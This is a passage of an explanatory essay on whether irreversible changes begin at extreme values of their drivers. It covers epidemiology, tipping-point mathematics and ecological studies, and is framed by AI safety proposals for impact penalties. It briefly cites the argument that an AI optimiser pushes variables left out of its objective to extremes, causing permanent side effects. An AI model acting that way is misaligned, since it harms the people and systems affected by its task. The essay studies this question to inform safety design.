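# Do irreversible changes cluster at extreme values of physical and social variables?

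## What would it mean for irreversible change to cluster at extremes?

An irreversible change persists after its cause is gone. Restoring the old climate, load or interest rate does not bring back an extinct species, a snapped beam or a failed bank. Such changes may happen mostly when some variable reaches an extreme, such as a drought worse than any on record or a load the designer never allowed for. Alternatively, many may begin under ordinary conditions.

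The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) safety because some people who want to build safe AI propose an impact penalty, which reduces a machine's reward more the more it changes the world. The online article *low impact* explains why. A designer could try to teach a machine exactly which parts of the world it must not disturb, but forgetting even one might lead to a catastrophe. The designer could instead build a machine that disturbs fewer variables in general. "Bad" and "important" depend on human values, which are hard to write down, but "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a machine could learn with a manageable amount of training.

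If irreversible changes happen mostly far from present conditions, that proposal is better supported, because a machine that stayed near those conditions would avoid most such changes without knowing what anybody values. If they don't, the machine could keep everything looking roughly as it does today and still cause permanent damage. Which is true is an empirical question, but the claim is ambiguous enough that two careful people could disagree about the same data only because they meant different things by it.

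### A pipe in winter

When water freezes and splits a pipe in an unheated attic, the pipe stays broken after the thaw. The outside temperature is the driver, meaning an outside condition that pushes a system, and the pipe's state is either intact or burst. The burst is an irreversible change because the state does not recover when the driver returns to its old value. A plumber can replace the pipe, so a definition of "irreversible" needs to specify a time and a cost. In this example, the change is irreversible if it can't be undone within one night without spending money.

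An extreme value of the driver is one far out in the driver's own past distribution. The cut-off is a choice, and here it is the outermost 5% unless stated otherwise. For example, a night is extreme if it is colder than 95% of the winter nights in the house's past. A moderate value is one within the range where the driver is found most of the time.

It matters that the cut-off comes from the distribution. Heath (2006), in *Combating Disease Mongering*, complains that medicine keeps lowering the line between normal and abnormal on scales that have no natural boundary, and cites European heart guidelines under which 76% of the adults in one Norwegian county would be at "increased risk". A line that three-quarters of the population are beyond doesn't mark extremes, though it may be useful for some purpose. Heath would rather have governments first choose a fraction to treat, such as the tenth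 of people most at risk, and then work out the blood pressure and cholesterol thresholds from that.

The remaining term is the baseline, the state or course of events from which someone measures distance. For the pipe, the baseline could be its state this afternoon or its state later if nobody does anything, which on the coldest night of the year may well be burst. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, describes a test for AI agents that raises the same choice, in which a vase on a conveyor belt is lost for good at the end unless the agent takes it off. Rescuing the vase is hardly any change from the starting state, but it is a change from what would have happened otherwise.

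Current conditions can also be extreme. If it is already minus 20 outside, a machine that keeps things close to how they are now keeps the pipe at the temperatures where it is most likely to burst.

### An extreme push or an extreme result

"Irreversible changes happen at extremes" could mean that the driver was extreme when the change began, or that the state is extreme once the change is over. People easily confuse the two meanings.

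The claim that irreversible changes end at extreme values is often true by definition. An extinct species has a population of zero, the lowest possible value, so every extinction ends at an extreme, even if it began in a year of average weather. Similarly, a failed firm has equity (the value of the owners' stake) of zero or less.

The claim about the driver can be false, which is why it is worth testing. Corrosion can open a pipe on a mild evening in October. The pipe is then as burst as any other, and the temperature was nothing special. (Perhaps the metal had worn unusually thin. Whether one can always find some extreme variable by looking hard enough is a problem of its own.)

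A machine that can predict the burst can avoid it because the outcome is so far from the baseline. Keeping the drivers moderate is an appealing safety measure because it might protect the pipe even when the machine can't predict the burst, but only the claim about drivers supports doing so.

### Risk rate and share of cases

Pipes are more likely to burst on a very cold night than on a mild one, but most bursts may still happen on milder nights because very cold nights are rare.

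The risk rate is the probability of irreversible change per unit of time, or per case, at a given value of the driver. The share of cases is the fraction of all irreversible changes that began in a given range of values. Exposure connects the two. It is the amount of time the system spends at each value, or the number of cases at that value.

> share from extremes = (exposure at extremes × risk rate at extremes) ÷ (the sum of exposure × risk rate over all values)

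Suppose, as an invented example, that a variable takes moderate values on 95% of nights and extreme values on 5%, and that the risk of a pipe bursting is 1 in 1,000 on a moderate night and 10 in 1,000 on an extreme one. Over 100,000 nights, the 95,000 moderate nights would produce about 95 bursts and the 5,000 extreme nights about 50. The extreme nights are ten times as dangerous but account for only about a third of the bursts (50 of 145).

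There are 19 moderate nights for every extreme one, so extreme nights would have to average 19 times as many bursts as moderate nights to produce half the total. In general, the ratio needed for an even split is the time spent at moderate values divided by the time spent at extremes, and it rises quickly as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter.

| Danger at extremes, relative to moderate values | Share of cases if extremes take up 10% of the time | 5% of the time | 1% of the time |
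|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 times | 53% | 34% | 9% |
| 19 times | 68% | 50% | 16% |
| 50 times | 85% | 72% | 34% |
| 100 times | 92% | 84% | 50% |

"Cluster" therefore has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, irreversible changes cluster at extremes if the share of changes that begin there is larger than the share of time spent there. When 34% of the bursts occur on 5% of the nights, they cluster heavily in this sense. The strong sense requires most of the changes to begin at extremes. The argument for keeping a machine near ordinary conditions depends on the strong sense. Evidence for the weak sense is much easier to find, and it can be tempting to use it as evidence for the strong one.

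The figure of a third slightly overstates how many of the bursts are due to extreme cold. If the owner heats the attic on all 5,000 extreme nights, those nights still carry the ordinary risk, and 5 pipes burst on them. The total falls from 145 to 100, a drop of 31%. Epidemiologists call this the population attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have happened without the exposure. Rossow and Norström (2012), in *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research*, contrast it with relative risk, the measure researchers report most often, which doesn't account for how common the exposure is. Spurling and Vinson (2005), in *Alcohol-Related Injuries*, give the standard formula, which multiplies the proportion of cases with the exposure by the relative risk minus one, then divides by the relative risk. (They use odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when the harm is rare.)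 For the pipes, this gives 50/145 × 9/10, which is also 31%.

This assumes that the share of time a system spends at extremes is fixed, but it can change. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that an optimiser tends to push variables left out of its objective to extreme values. If a system came to spend half its time at extremes, with the same two risk rates as before, 91% of the cases would begin there. The share of past cases that began at extremes therefore depends on how much time the system spent there as well as on how dangerous extremes are.

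### Rose's argument

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) discusses the same problem in preventive medicine. Doctors naturally try to prevent disease by screening people and treating those at high risk. Rose described the aim as something like cutting off the end of the risk distribution. Keeping a machine's surroundings away from extreme values is the same sort of strategy. Rose objected that the end of the distribution may not hold most of the cases.

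One example is how the risk of Down's syndrome varies with the mother's age. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of the births with Down's syndrome because they had 78% of all births. Mothers over 45 had a risk of 34.6 per 1,000, almost fifty times as high, but accounted for 2% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and above had 1% of the births and 13% of the cases. By the rates in Rose's table, their risk was about 15 times the average risk for younger mothers. It would have had to be 99 times as high for them to account for half the cases.

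Rose concluded that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk, and that this "seems to be common". Later writers usually call this the prevention paradox, but Rose gave that name to one of its consequences, that a measure that does a population much good offers little to each participant. Where possible, Rose preferred to shift the whole distribution of exposure rather than only trim its tail.

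Newer data often show the same pattern. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, applied existing risk scores to about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, and followed their health records for up to 29 years. With the best-performing score, the fifth of people at highest risk accounted for 31.9% of later dementia cases. That group was only about twice as likely as the rest to develop dementia, so it was unlikely to account for most cases. The researchers scored people only once, at the start, and some of those at "normal" risk may have moved into the top fifth later.

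*Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries* (Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2013) found a much steeper gradient when it compared injured patients at a large Oslo hospital with drinkers in a Norwegian national survey. The odds of an alcohol-related injury were 34 times as high for people who got drunk several times a week as for drinkers who never got drunk. Those who got drunk several times a month or more made up 6.6% of drinkers and 41.6% of the injured. Their odds of injury were therefore roughly ten times everyone else's, which nearly matches the example of the pipes. Most such injuries heal, so they are evidence about the arithmetic and not about irreversible change. Only about half of the people the survey approached took part. If heavy drinkers were less likely to respond, 6.6% is too low and the true concentration is weaker than it looks.

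### When the argument fails

Rose wrote "may", and his argument does not always hold. It depends on whether risk rises faster than exposure falls toward the extremes. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* (Mannan, 2020) notes that when many cases arise in a high-risk group, targeting that group can be the more efficient policy. Rossow and colleagues cite the sociologist Ole-Jørgen Skog for the point that if risk rises roughly linearly with the number of heavy drinking occasions, the low-risk majority can be expected to suffer most of the harm, because it accounts for most of those occasions.

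A steeper risk curve can reverse the answer. Let the driver follow a bell curve, and let *x* be its distance from the average in standard deviations. Exposure is then proportional to exp(−*x*²/2). Let the risk rate multiply by the same factor with every standard deviation, so that it is proportional to exp(*kx*). Multiplying the two shows that cases are distributed in proportion to exp(−(*x* − *k*)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved outward by *k*. The outermost 5% on one side begins at *x* = 1.645, so half of the cases fall there when *k* is 1.645, which means that risk grows about 5.2-fold with each standard deviation. The outermost 5% holds 17% of the cases if risk only doubles with each standard deviation, and 74% if it grows tenfold.

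Some risks jump at a threshold. If pipes never burst above a certain temperature and often burst below it, whether bursts cluster at an extreme depends only on whether temperatures that low were rare in the past. Medicine has cases close to this. Vineis (2025), in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, agrees with Rose on nearly everything but accepts that screening newborns for phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder of metabolism, has been a success. Almost all the risk is in a small group that a test can identify, and a simple diet protects them.

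Whether a high-risk group accounts for most of the harm can also depend on where the cut-off is set, so "most" is a poor summary when the group's share is close to half. In the Norwegian data, moving the cut-off from drunkenness several times a month to drunkenness once a month enlarges the high-risk group from 6.6% to 11.9% of drinkers and raises its share of the injuries from a minority (41.6%) to a majority (54.7%). Sherk, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada*, found that the heaviest-drinking tenth accounted for 44.7% of alcohol-caused deaths among men and 46.9% among women. In an earlier Canadian study they cite, which used the national drinking guidelines as the cut-off, the top 12% accounted for 62% of the deaths.

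Sherk and colleagues have a better method, which they call a harm density function. For each level of average daily drinking, in grams of alcohol, they multiplied the proportion of people at that level by their lifetime risk of an alcohol-caused death. This is the formula for the share of cases, without a cut-off. The curve peaks at 25 grams a day for men and 13 for women, about half the level at which the top tenth begins. Few of the systems where irreversible change matters most have records good enough to draw such a curve.

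The answer also depends on when the driver is measured. Spurling and Vinson describe an Australian survey in which 67 people reported harm from intoxication. Of these, 25% counted as hazardous drinkers by their average drinking and 87% by what they drank on the day of the harm. The figure for the day is clearly the right one for testing whether the driver was extreme when the change began, because a yearly average can hide the spike that did the damage. But even when drinking is measured on the day, much of the harm can still come from moderate amounts. Spurling and Vinson asked 2,517 injured patients in Missouri what they had drunk in the six hours before the injury and compared it with the same hours a day earlier. Drinking accounted for 10.6% of the injuries, and 43% of that share came from amounts usually considered safe, fewer than five drinks for a man or four for a woman. Among the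 more serious injuries, these amounts accounted for over half of the share due to drinking.

No choice of cut-off or timing helps when a driver never varies, because its own record then contains no extreme values. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility. Similarly, a lake that has received heavy fertiliser run-off in every measured year could turn from clear to turbid in a typical year, and the run-off could still be the cause.

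## Where does the theory of tipping points place irreversible change?

A lake that turns turbid in a typical year may have been close to a tipping point, a value of the driver at which a small further push causes a large, self-sustaining change of state. In theory, a system can make such a change in several ways. Some require the driver to reach a value the system has never been through before, while others can happen when the driver is at an ordinary value. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether irreversible changes cluster at extremes, but it does show what to measure to find out.

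Below, a change counts as irreversible if it lasts at least 1,000 of the model's time units after the driver returns to its old value. An extreme value is still one in the outermost 5% on the dangerous side.

### The fold

The standard model is a single equation, which Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, use as a building block for larger systems:

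> dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here *x* is the state, μ is the driver, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast the state changes. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) uses the same kind of curve to describe ocean circulation, the Greenland ice sheet and the algae in shallow lakes qualitatively.

The state *x* stops changing wherever μ = *x*³ − *x*. When μ is 0, that happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because *x* returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge. Plotted against *x*, the curve *x*³ − *x* has a peak of √(4/27), or about 0.385, and a trough of about −0.385, so there are two stable states when μ is between those values and only one when it is outside them.

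Suppose the system starts at −1 and μ rises slowly from 0. As μ approaches 0.385, *x* rises gradually to about −0.58. At that point, called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, the lower stable state merges with the unstable one, both disappear, and *x* rises to about 1.15. If μ then returns to 0, *x* settles at 1 and stays there. Returning it to −1 requires lowering μ to −0.385. This difference between the driver values at which the forward and reverse shifts happen is called hysteresis.

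The jump happens at the edge of the band, but it is permanent only because the system has two stable states inside the band. If the driver always stayed outside the band, the system would have only one stable state at each driver value, and which state it settled into would not depend on its history.

If the driver moves slowly and nothing else disturbs the system, any forced jump at the fold must happen at a record value of the driver, so all such changes would begin at extremes. A system that has been in its lower state for as long as anyone has kept records can't have spent long with μ above 0.385 in that time, or it would already have jumped. The record may be only slightly above past values, though. If μ has hovered around 0.35 for a century, a 10% rise is enough.

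The prediction weakens when there are several drivers. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), argue that most real thresholds are surfaces in a space of many drivers, so moderate amounts of two stresses can together cross a threshold that neither would cross alone. In the fold model, suppose μ is the sum of two independent drivers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. If both are at 0.2, the sum is 0.4 and the system jumps. Each driver exceeds 0.2 about 9% of the time, so neither is extreme by the 5% cut-off, but their sum is, because it exceeds 0.4 only 3% of the time. The second driver can also be another tipping system. In the networks that Kohler and colleagues study, each element adds its own state, multiplied by a coupling strength, to the drivers of its neighbours. With a coupling of 0.1,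 a neighbour that jumps from −1 to 1 raises μ by 0.2, enough to push an element at 0.19 past the edge.

Measured hysteresis is also weaker evidence of a fold than it looks, because a system that responds slowly to its driver can show it too. Garnier, Hulot and Petchey (2020), in *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, simulated a simple ecosystem while raising its driver and lowering it again. With weak feedback, the ecosystem had only one stable state at every driver value. Its state followed the same path both ways when the driver took 20,000 steps to go up and down, but the paths differed when it took 200, because the state lagged behind. The researchers then warmed 30 jars of microbes from 15 to 25°C and cooled them again over about two months. Jars with less gas exchange, and so stronger feedback, tended to show more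 hysteresis, but none shifted suddenly between two states, and the researchers think the hysteresis was only apparent. Such a lag ends with time, so it isn't irreversible change in the sense used here.

### Chance jumps before the edge

Real systems also have noise, meaning small random pushes from weather, accidents and so on. Enough of these pushes in the same direction can carry the state over the ridge while μ is still well inside the band.

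To estimate how long this takes, picture the state as a ball in a landscape with height *V* = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − μ*x*. The stable states are valleys and the unstable state is the ridge between them. If the noise has strength *D* (technically, each random kick is scaled by √(2*D*)), the average wait for a jump is given by Kramers' formula, which Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews:

> T ≈ 2π ÷ √(curvature of the valley × curvature of the ridge) × exp(ΔV ÷ D)

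ΔV is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, and the curvatures are the absolute values of the second derivative of *V* at the valley floor and the top of the ridge. At μ = 0, the ridge is 0.25 high and the curvatures are 2 and 1. With *D* = 0.025, the formula gives a wait of 4.44 × e¹⁰, or about 98,000 time units. At μ = 0.19, halfway to the edge, the ridge is 0.0885 above the floor of the lower valley and the curvatures are 1.36 and 0.88, so the wait is 5.74 × e³·⁵⁴, or about 200 time units.

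| Driver μ | Ridge height ÷ noise strength | Average wait by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 2,700 |
| 0.19 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 23 (unreliable) |
| 0.38 | 0.01 | 35 (meaningless) |

A small disturbance at μ = 0 shrinks by almost two-thirds in half a time unit. If a disturbance in a lake takes six months to shrink that much, one time unit is a year.

The formula works best when the ridge is many times higher than *D*. Berglund also gives an exact integral for one-dimensional systems, which numerically gives a wait of about 102,000 at μ = 0 and 220 at μ = 0.19. The formula's waits are about 4% and 11% too short, respectively, which is good enough here. By μ = 0.3 the ridge is no higher than *D*, and the approximation has no justification. At the fold, the curvatures vanish and the formula gives an infinite or zero wait, as Berglund and Gentz (2008) point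 out in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*. This is why the wait in the last row of the table gets longer just before the valley disappears.

Near the edge, chance jumps are also much more likely to go from the lower valley to the upper one than back. At μ = 0.19 the upper valley is much deeper, and the average wait for a jump back is about 540 million time units. Even if μ returns to 0, the average wait is still 98,000 time units, so the jump easily meets the definition of irreversible.

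When the ridge is high compared with the noise, the chance of a jump per unit of time is roughly constant at a given μ, so the risk rate is one divided by the average wait. This rate rises about 500-fold as μ moves halfway to the edge. The increase favors clustering at extremes, but the share of cases there also depends on how much time the system spends at those values. As an invented example, suppose that μ drifts slowly around 0, with its values following a bell curve, and that somebody resets the system to its lower state after each jump.

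- If the standard deviation of μ is 0.02, about a fifth of the jumps begin in the top 5% of its values.
- If it is 0.05, about half do.
- If it is 0.1, about four-fifths do.

The three cases have the same equation and noise and differ only in how widely the driver varies, so the physics of the system alone can't determine whether irreversible changes cluster at extreme values. In the middle case, the typical jump begins at a μ of about 0.08, only a fifth of the way to the fold. The fold is nearly eight standard deviations away, so the driver would practically never reach it. An extreme value in the driver's distribution can therefore be very different from a value close to the tipping point.

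Often the driver drifts steadily towards the fold, its critical value. Herbert and Bouchet (2017), in *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation*, show that whether the jump then comes early or late depends on one number, which increases with the noise and decreases with the speed of the drift. When this number is above about 4, the jump happens on average before the driver reaches the fold. When it is lower, the jump happens on average afterwards, because the state needs time to leave. A slower drift gives the noise more time to cause a jump at each value along the way. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) finds both cases when it fits the fold model to two time series. In one, the median time of the jump was 11,000 years before the median time at which the driver reached its critical value. In the other, the jump was more likely to come after the critical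 value.

### The kind of noise matters

Kramers' formula assumes noise that follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so the risk of tipping is never exactly zero, however far the driver is from the threshold. Deser, Römer and colleagues (2025), in *Chaotic Kramers' Law*, argue that fast but bounded fluctuations are sometimes more realistic. They replaced the random noise in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation with chaotic forcing, which looks random but never exceeds a certain size. Jumps happened only when the forcing was large enough, and their waiting times then followed a version of Kramers' formula surprisingly well.

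In the fold model, if random pushes never add more than 0.1 to μ, the system cannot jump while μ is below 0.285, however long μ stays there. Bounded noise therefore makes a band of moderate values safe, which is the most favourable case for a policy of staying near ordinary conditions. However, it is hard to establish from data that the noise is bounded, because the largest fluctuation observed so far may not be the largest possible.

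Noise can also have heavier tails than a bell curve, which makes huge pushes rare but not vanishingly so. Lucarini, Serdukova and Margazoglou (2021), in *Lévy-noise versus Gaussian-noise-induced Transitions in the Ghil-Sellers Energy Balance Model*, simulated a planet with a warm state and a frozen "snowball" state under random changes in sunlight. A jump between states requires an unlikely run of many small pushes in the same direction under bell-curve noise, but only a single huge push under heavy-tailed noise. Lucarini and colleagues compare such huge pushes to what insurers call acts of God, such as an asteroid impact or a massive volcanic eruption.

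The driver's background level matters less under heavy-tailed noise. *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems* (2025) notes that the probability of a large push under this kind of noise falls only as a power of its size. In the fold model, the distance from the lower valley to the ridge shrinks from 1 to 0.69 as μ goes from 0 to 0.19. If the probability of a push is inversely proportional to its size to the power 1.5, weak heavy-tailed noise makes a jump only about 1.7 times as likely at 0.19 as at 0, compared with 500 times for bell-curve noise. Most jumps would then begin at ordinary background levels, because the system spends most of its time there, but the push itself would be extreme. Whether irreversible changes cluster at extreme values therefore depends on whether one measures the background level or the push, just as the Australian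 drinkers' yearly averages did not show what they drank on the day.

### Changing too fast

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, separate tipping at a fold and tipping by noise from a third kind, rate-induced tipping, in which the driver changes too fast for the state to keep up. Their simplest example is

> dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ rising at a constant rate r

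Here λ is the driver, and μ is now a fixed positive number. For any fixed λ, there is a stable state at −λ − √μ and an unstable one at −λ + √μ. Raising λ moves both states by the same amount, so they never get closer together and no value of λ is a tipping point.

Let *y* = *x* + λ be the state's position relative to the sliding pair. When λ moves at rate *r*, d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − μ + *r*. If *r* is less than μ, *y* can settle at −√(μ − *r*), and the state follows the moving stable state at a constant lag. If *r* is greater than μ, the right-hand side is positive for every *y*, so *y* grows without limit and the system escapes. For a given μ, this threshold depends on how fast λ moves, not on its starting value.

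To escape, the state has to fall behind by 2√μ, the gap between the stable and unstable states, so in this model the driver λ must move at least that far, however fast it goes. With μ = 1 and *r* = 1.1, λ has to keep rising for about 8 time units and cover a distance of nearly 9 before the state crosses over. If λ stops earlier, the system recovers. Although the change can happen at any level of λ, it requires this minimum distance, which matters for anyone hoping to prevent such changes by penalising distance.

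The same researchers ran a simple climate model, moving its settings between the same two values at different speeds. At a rate of 0.18 per year, the temperature drifted away and then returned, but at 0.19 per year it never returned.

Rate-induced tipping predicts that the driver's sustained speed will be unusual, though its level need not be. If the driver had moved that fast for that long before, the system would already have tipped. A forced jump at a fold needs a record level for the same reason. A researcher who records only levels could therefore conclude that a rate-induced change began under ordinary conditions, when a researcher who records speeds would class it as extreme.

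Tipping away from a fold also gives less warning. A system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a fold, and observers can sometimes detect this slowing. Abrams and colleagues note that tipping caused by noise or by the speed of change doesn't produce this signal.

In *To tip or not to tip* (2026), Börner and Dijkstra put all of these mechanisms into one toy model, with a fold at a driver value of 1. The system did not tip when the driver rose slowly to 0.9, but it did when the driver rose slowly to 1.1. With noise, it tipped while the driver was constant at 0.22. A rise to 0.7 tipped it when the rise took a seventh of the simulated period but not when it took a fifth. A brief excursion past the fold did not necessarily tip it. Börner and Dijkstra changed the system's other settings between these runs, so the results show that tipping at 0.22 is possible but not how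 common it is.

### States with no way back

In the fold model, some value of the driver always undoes the jump, but no value undoes extinction. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. A population of zero is absorbing because no improvement in the climate or food supply can produce offspring when no animals are left.

Berglund works through the simplest version, a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability at each step until it reaches one of two boundaries. The probability of reaching the lower boundary first falls linearly as the starting point rises. A population of 100 animals that is equally likely to gain or lose one at each step therefore has a 90% chance of reaching zero before it reaches 1,000. With no upper boundary, the population is certain to reach zero eventually.

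Nothing about the environment changes during any of this, so the driver is moderate in every case, even though the population passes through very low numbers on the way to zero. (Real populations are rarely this neutral. If births exceed deaths on average, the walk has an upward drift, and a run of bad luck long enough to finish off a large population becomes very unlikely without some outside shock.)

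A system with two valleys and some noise will eventually jump back, even if it takes 540 million time units, but a system that enters an absorbing state never leaves it. The chance of permanent loss therefore grows the longer the system is exposed to even a small risk. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year gives a 63% chance of loss within 1,000 years.

### What counts as tipping

Researchers disagree about which of these changes should be called tipping, and the choice affects what we can conclude from a list of tipping events. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Börner and Dijkstra object that the word "often" makes both properties optional. They also point out that even a linear system, which cannot tip, may look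 irreversible if it has enough inertia, and that testing for irreversibility requires reversing the driver.

Under their alternative, a system tips when a self-reinforcing feedback makes it respond out of proportion to its driver and then stay in a new regime. To test for this, they fit a linear model to the system's response to its driver before the change. If the model keeps mispredicting the response afterwards, and a known feedback explains why, the system has tipped. The new regime has to last only as long as the transition did, and the change may be reversible.

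Abrams and colleagues keep the threshold requirement, alongside self-reinforcing feedback and persistence. They place persistence on a scale from changes people can reverse with some effort to effectively irreversible ones, such as extinction and the collapse of an ice sheet. Their definition is closer to irreversibility, but neither definition separates irreversible changes from reversible ones. The population that drifted to zero by bad luck would not meet either definition because it needed no feedback, while a communication platform that everybody joined and could later leave might meet both.

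Timing is the more serious problem for testing whether changes begin at extremes. Börner and Dijkstra warn that people often label the visible break in a time series as the tipping point, although it generally doesn't show where the threshold was. In a slow system, the break comes after the threshold has been crossed. If the driver kept rising in the meantime, its value at the break is higher than its value at the threshold, and a researcher who uses the later value will overestimate how extreme the driver was. By contrast, Scheffer (2001) reports in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that certain shallow lakes switch back and forth without obvious external forcing. This could be due to chance or to a driver that nobody measured.

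*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) tries to connect thresholds directly to extremes. It models an AI system with a control parameter, such as computing power, that varies at random around a critical threshold. The loss is zero unless the parameter exceeds the threshold, in which case the system jumps to a harmful state. Its theorem is that the probability of a very large loss is nearly the same as the probability of crossing the threshold, so limiting one limits the other.

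This holds if the loss becomes enormous as soon as the parameter passes the threshold. It doesn't hold in Perrier's worked example, where the harm grows roughly as a power of the distance beyond the threshold. A larger loss there requires a larger overshoot, but the theorem applies only if the required overshoot shrinks towards zero. A small crossing would then do modest damage, and the worst outcomes would come only from parameter values far past the threshold. The assumption of zero loss below the threshold also excludes chance jumps and rate-induced tipping.

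Even where the theorem holds, "tail event" refers to the size of the loss, not the value of the parameter. If a threshold lay in the middle of the parameter's distribution, half of all ordinary draws would cross it.

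## Do ecosystems shift for good mainly under extreme pressure?

Ecologists have looked for tipping points in real ecosystems for decades and still disagree about how common they are. One review, *A multi-realm perspective on applying potential tipping points to environmental decision making* (2023), calls shifts such as forest to savanna, or clear lake to turbid lake, "now well documented". That may be true and still tell us little about how often ecosystems shift. Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues point out in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (2022) that a number of supporting cases can show that a theory can be right, but finding the proportion of cases in which it is right also requires counting the ecosystems that came under pressure and didn't shift. To learn whether shifts cluster at extremes, we also need to know how strong the pressure was when each shift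 began.

Here, a change counts as irreversible if it lasts at least 20 years after people remove the pressure that caused it and take no further steps, such as restocking, to help the ecosystem recover. "Extreme" still means the worst 5% of an ecosystem's own past, but few ecological studies report that history. Most compare many sites or experiments, so their "high pressure" means high compared with the rest of the sample.

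### Thousands of experiments, few thresholds

Perhaps the most thorough search for thresholds is a 2020 synthesis led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand, a co-author of Norberg's. It covers 4,601 comparisons between an ecosystem under some pressure (warming, fertiliser, fishing, the loss of species) and a similar one without it. The comparisons come from 36 sets of results in 24 meta-analyses. All are field experiments or observations, and they measure processes and bulk properties such as soil respiration or plant biomass. The team expressed each response as the logarithm of the ratio between the two ecosystems, so a fivefold rise and a fivefold fall count as equally large.

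They then ran three tests on each set.

| What the team tested for | Sets that showed it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The responses change as pressure rises | 23 |
| The spread of the responses changes as pressure rises | 8 |
| The responses form two or more separate clusters | 0 |

A gradual response would also pass the test in the top row, so those 23 sets are not evidence of thresholds. The test of spread is more informative, because if a given pressure has pushed only some ecosystems past a threshold, responses should vary more than they do at lower pressures. Eight sets passed this test, but in three of them the spread grew only at the very highest pressure, and in two it shrank. The other three appear to show thresholds, and they cover the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. Separate clusters of responses would be the most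 direct sign of alternative stable states, but no set came close to showing them.

Hillebrand and colleagues also put all the pressures on a common scale and pooled the results. The spread of responses now rose clearly, but only in the top 3.5% of the range of pressures. They call this a "sledgehammer effect" and regard it as trivial because a strong enough pressure will transform any ecosystem. Many of the experiments were designed to imitate a harsher future, so their strongest pressures often exceed anything the ecosystem has experienced.

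That result supports the idea that drastic change happens mainly at extremes, but the same data also contain evidence against it. The typical response was a 1.5- to 2-fold change, yet even at the smallest pressures the middle 90% of responses included changes of more than fivefold. Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that people who expect thresholds will underestimate the effects of small pressures. Some of those large responses are probably due to chance, because two untreated patches of the same meadow can differ a good deal in biomass.

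Neither result shows whether irreversible changes cluster at extremes. The comparisons measure how far an ecosystem changed under pressure, not whether it recovered afterwards, and a fivefold increase in algae may be gone by winter. The data also can't show what share of changes occur under extreme pressure, because experimenters chose the pressures, and how often they apply 4°C of warming doesn't reflect how often forests experience it.

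### How pooling hides a threshold

Steven Lade and three colleagues replied in 2021 that the synthesis could not have found most thresholds even if they existed. Suppose 100 lakes each turn turbid abruptly, but at different phosphorus concentrations spread evenly between 50 and 200 micrograms per litre. At 50 none is turbid, at 125 half are, and at 200 all are. The lakes' average clarity falls in a straight line as phosphorus rises, even though each lake changes abruptly.

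In this example, a test for two clusters would still work, because every lake is either clear or turbid. It stops working when the lakes also differ in how turbid they become and the measurements are noisy. In Hillebrand's own simulations, the three tests together distinguished thresholds from gradual change in nearly every scenario when the data had no noise. With only moderate noise, the test for clusters lost all its power. The test of spread needed almost ideal data unless every ecosystem had the same threshold, which is unlikely. The zero in the table is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

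Something similar happens in the beech woods of the New Forest in southern England, where many of the big trees are dying. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* (Evans, Newton and colleagues, 2017), a study of these woods, cites a 50-year record of one of them. Plots 20 metres across often lost their living trees abruptly, with clear thresholds. Over the whole wood, the loss followed a straight line because different parts died at different times.

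Evans and colleagues also compared 60 plots at different stages of dieback, from intact to completely dead. Of the 86 variables they measured, 44 responded non-linearly and 13 met their criteria for a threshold, including the numbers of lichen and root fungus species. Only one of the 27 soil functions met the criteria. The criteria required a curve to fit clearly better than a straight line, which is much easier to show than a jump between two stable states. Still, the numbers of lichen and root fungus species began to fall sharply as soon as the forest began to lose trees, not when it was nearly gone.

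Hillebrand and Lade disagree mainly about what to do when nobody can locate a threshold, not about how ecosystems behave. Hillebrand's team accept that their results don't rule out tipping points, but they argue that a limit is arbitrary if it rests on a threshold that data can't reveal. Lade and colleagues answer that knowing a threshold exists can be enough to make people careful. They cite experiments in Colombian fishing communities, where participants avoided overusing a shared resource once they knew there was a threshold. They add that a limit doesn't have to mark a threshold, since people can set one at the level of damage they are willing to accept. Both points seem right, but they justify caution about pressure in general and aren't evidence that ordinary pressure is safe.

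### Shifts that take centuries

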